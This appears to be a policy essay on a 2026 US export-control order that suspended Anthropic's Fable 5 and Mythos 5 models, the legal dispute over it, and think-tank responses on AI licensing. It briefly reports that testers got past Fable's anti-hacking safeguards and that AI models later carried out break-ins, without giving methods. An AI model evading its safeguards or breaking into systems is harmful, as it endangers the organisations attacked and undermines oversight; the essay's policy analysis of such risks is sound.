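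The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop officials from using their existing powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

### The June 12 letter

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. By midnight the company had switched off both models for everyone.

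Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment. Officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time they had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

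The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Suppose a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, on a temporary work visa, asks Fable to check some code. On the government's apparent theory, Anthropic would be exporting to Canada by letting her use the model, but not if she had a green card.

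Anthropic had no quick way to tell these users apart. The R Street Institute explains that customers registered with an email address and were not asked their nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software. Anthropic could perhaps have readmitted people who proved their status with official documents, but it could not have checked millions of users in one evening. Requiring documents would also have ended anonymous use, a result Cato objects to when legislators propose age checks.

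R Street concludes that export controls work only where there are physical goods to inspect. That is partly right, since an American user could still have passed the model's answers to a foreigner. But a model that runs only on its developer's servers is easy to turn off, as Anthropic did within hours, though it was difficult to block some users without blocking the rest.

### Is using a model an export?

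The legal question is whether Anthropic "releases" its technology to someone who types a prompt and reads the reply. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the word considerably. A user never sees the model's weights or source code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code (machine code), even though an expert can laboriously work backward from it to the source code.

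Congress may read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered them. The letter's citations also fit badly. One was to a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national.

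The government could plausibly reply that access to a model can transfer some of its technology, because a rival laboratory can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method known as distillation. It could also point to the rules' definition of "technology", which Rozenshtein notes includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular outputs.

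The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. The Commerce Department began easing the restrictions three days later, so the courts may never have to settle the question.

### The security case

Sacks, giving the government's side, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards against hacking. The partner was reportedly Amazon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

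If that is accurate, the government had a reasonable case for acting fast. Someone who obtains a working cyberweapon can use it the same day, whereas a public rulemaking takes months. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had financial reasons to want Fable on sale. Later that summer, developers disclosed break-ins by AI models, which make the general fear more credible but don't show how serious this weakness was. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

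Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, thought the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide between them.

The ban on foreigners fit the danger poorly, whichever side was right. It would have barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from helping to fix the flaw, but it would not have stopped an American criminal from exploiting it. The government also left GPT-5.5 on the market. An order to withdraw Fable until Anthropic repaired it would have affected the public in much the same way and been more clearly connected to the risk. Officials may have chosen the ban because export law was the tool they had.

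### Staged releases and an unpublished framework

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day but limited access to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news".

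| Model | Restriction | Began | Eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Off for all users | June 12 | June 26, for listed companies and agencies |
| Fable 5 | Off for all users | June 12 | By July 1, with tighter safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview for selected partners | June 26 | July 8, when officials cleared a broad launch |

The public lost access to Fable for less than three weeks, and clearance for GPT-5.6 took 12 days. Both periods were short compared with drug approval, but substantial in an industry where developers release new models every few months.

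On July 17, CNBC reported that officials had started to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The order set an August 1 deadline for the details of the voluntary review. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had met the deadline but refused to disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. More than ten companies discussed the framework with officials on August 4. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that only the companies at the meeting could learn the details, and that nobody in the White House had sole charge of AI oversight.

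The White House's plan for vetting AI models would exempt open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Libertarians had long predicted that federal vetting would crush open models, but so far it has spared them. The exemption makes less sense for security, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the secret framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The exemption reduces this problem for now, but a new company approaching the frontier with a closed model can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen. This disadvantage is better evidence for the libertarian theory of regulatory capture than anything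 in the 2023 debate, although the large companies may not have asked for the secrecy.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covered. News since then has mostly concerned CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement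 raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

That weakens the plan Londoño favored in May. He valued the center's tests because they independently checked what companies said about their own models. If the center's staff answer to the officials who decide whether to restrict a model, a company in a dispute with the White House has less reason to trust its test results.

Meanwhile, President Trump continued to praise self-regulation. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Duball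 notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump still opposed federal legislation. Developers had to plan their next releases around both his promise and the government's actions in June.

### What the institutes said

Cato responded first. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, judged the June 12 letter by three principles of the rule of law. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), written for Cato the next day, he argued that it failed all of them:

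1. **Publicity.** People should know the rules that govern them, but the public learned of the order from Anthropic, not from the government.
2. **Prospectivity.** People should be able to adjust their conduct to a rule beforehand. A few scholars had foreseen this use of export controls, but AI companies had not planned for it.
3. **Legality.** Officials should act only where they have clear authority, and it was doubtful that export law covered the use of a model.

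He added a fourth principle, that the government should treat like cases alike. The legality objection is strong, for the reasons the *Harvard Law Review* gives. The first two objections apply as much to export law in general, because these letters are confidential and take immediate effect by design. That may be acceptable for a shipment of chips to a foreign military, but is much harder to defend for a service the public already uses. Two weeks later the government made a request to OpenAI, which partly answers the complaint about equal treatment, though Anthropic had received a legal order.

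R Street called the letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". It overstated the disclaimer by claiming that the executive order explicitly bars mandatory licensing, but the letter and the order were plainly at odds. R Street worried most that the letter set a precedent for any later administration to switch off a model it found inconvenient, without having to show harm.

Thierer told Politico that the review was "not voluntary at all", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". His suspicion had some basis. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its refusal to permit certain military and surveillance uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the White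 House also slowed down OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, and it let Fable return within weeks. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made officials act faster without being their only reason for acting.

R Street also predicted that other countries would stop relying on American models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) offers some support. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, though, so the release shows that competitors saw a selling point but doesn't show that many customers switched.

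### Did the episode confirm the libertarian warning?

To people who already distrusted licensing, the events of June seemed to prove them right. Officials promised a voluntary process, then used secret standards to punish a company they disliked, and its main competitor soon agreed to a delay. Londoño had predicted that an approval agency would punish politically disfavored companies, and in July he thought the White House had created a worse version of such an agency.

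The facts support this warning's point about discretion. No public rule told Anthropic what would make Fable too dangerous to sell, and it had to negotiate privately to get the model back. But none of this happened under a licensing law, which could have required published criteria and a right of appeal. Londoño's claim that an established process like the FDA's "guarantees due process" is too generous, since he also accuses the agency of delaying drugs for political reasons. Still, a company that thinks the FDA has treated it unfairly can challenge a formal decision.

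### Or did resistance to rules leave a gap?

The rival explanation is that opponents of regulation helped bring this about. Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, made this argument on May 26, before the letter. They thought the canceled order was about as mild as a federal response could be, and warned that without a settled process, the White House would have to improvise under pressure when the first serious AI cyber threat came, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Seventeen days later, the White House did roughly what they had warned about. Sacks, who had helped stop the order because it might lead to licensing, then defended a far harsher measure.

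The prediction was impressive, but canceling the ceremony probably made little difference to what happened in June. If Trump had signed the order on May 21 with the same 60-day deadline, the framework would have been due on July 20, more than five weeks after the letter. If Congress had passed a law in 2025, it might have been ready in time.

The institutes had not opposed every such law. Thierer had asked Congress for a national framework in 2025 and proposed more authority for CAISI. Frazier told a House committee the same year that regulating frontier models belonged with Congress, and he repeated the point that December in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025). When the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026, Thierer and Neil Chilson both said it was time for Congress to act, according to Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern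 AI* (2026).

But the institutes wanted a federal law mainly to override state rules, not to deal with a dangerous model. The Cato Institute liked the March framework partly because it was not an all-encompassing AI statute. On national security, the framework, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, recommended plans to "mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. A law with only that provision would not have specified whether officials could suspend Fable, on what evidence, or for how long. Thierer's proposal for CAISI came closest to addressing these questions, because it might have produced a neutral finding about the weakness.

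The institutes also had too much confidence in voluntary testing. Anthropic says it tested the model with government officials and that they assured it the model was safe. This gave the company no legal protection when other officials changed their minds. A voluntary test binds neither side, but a license gives its holder a right to sell that the government must usually justify taking away. Libertarians had rightly described licensing as a burden on companies but paid less attention to the protection it can offer them.

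Both explanations are partly right. Officials used broad discretion badly, and they had that discretion because Congress had written no specific rules. The institutes bear only a small share of the responsibility for the lack of rules, because the president opposed legislation, Congress was divided, and parts of the industry lobbied against even a voluntary review. Even a new law might not have been enough, because officials could still have used export controls unless Congress had also limited their use against AI models.

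### What statute each would accept

Cato's position has moved furthest. In July Londoño asked Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" with constitutional checks on regulators and clear standards that apply only to significant risks. Frazier quoted, apparently with approval, Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and technically grounded process. Cato could probably accept a narrow emergency power to suspend a model if officials had to publish their reasons and face an appeal. It would want a short list of duties for developers, since the Cato Institute (2026) warned three days before the letter that an overly prescriptive framework could prevent future improvements.

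R Street has been less specific. In its response to the letter, it asks for "durable and predictable" rules but does not say whether the government should ever be able to stop a release. Thierer's earlier proposals suggest that R Street would accept national testing through CAISI in return for broad preemption, but would reject any requirement to wait for approval. To address R Street's worry about precedent, Congress would also need to restrict the use of export controls on models that companies offer as a service.

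Mercatus has changed its position the least. It opposes early licensing and rules that apply to models themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a power to suspend a model before it has harmed anyone. Mercatus would more readily support a law that limits what officials can do.

The emergency power will be the hardest provision to agree on. The FRONTIER Act contains one, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Center for American Progress would attach conditions close to those Cato wants, and would also let Congress override the power's use, whichever law the president relied on. A libertarian who rejects even this limited power has to explain what the government should do when a model on public sale can break into a bank and its developer refuses to withdraw it. Ordinary lawsuits would come too late, and the current alternative is another letter like the one in June.
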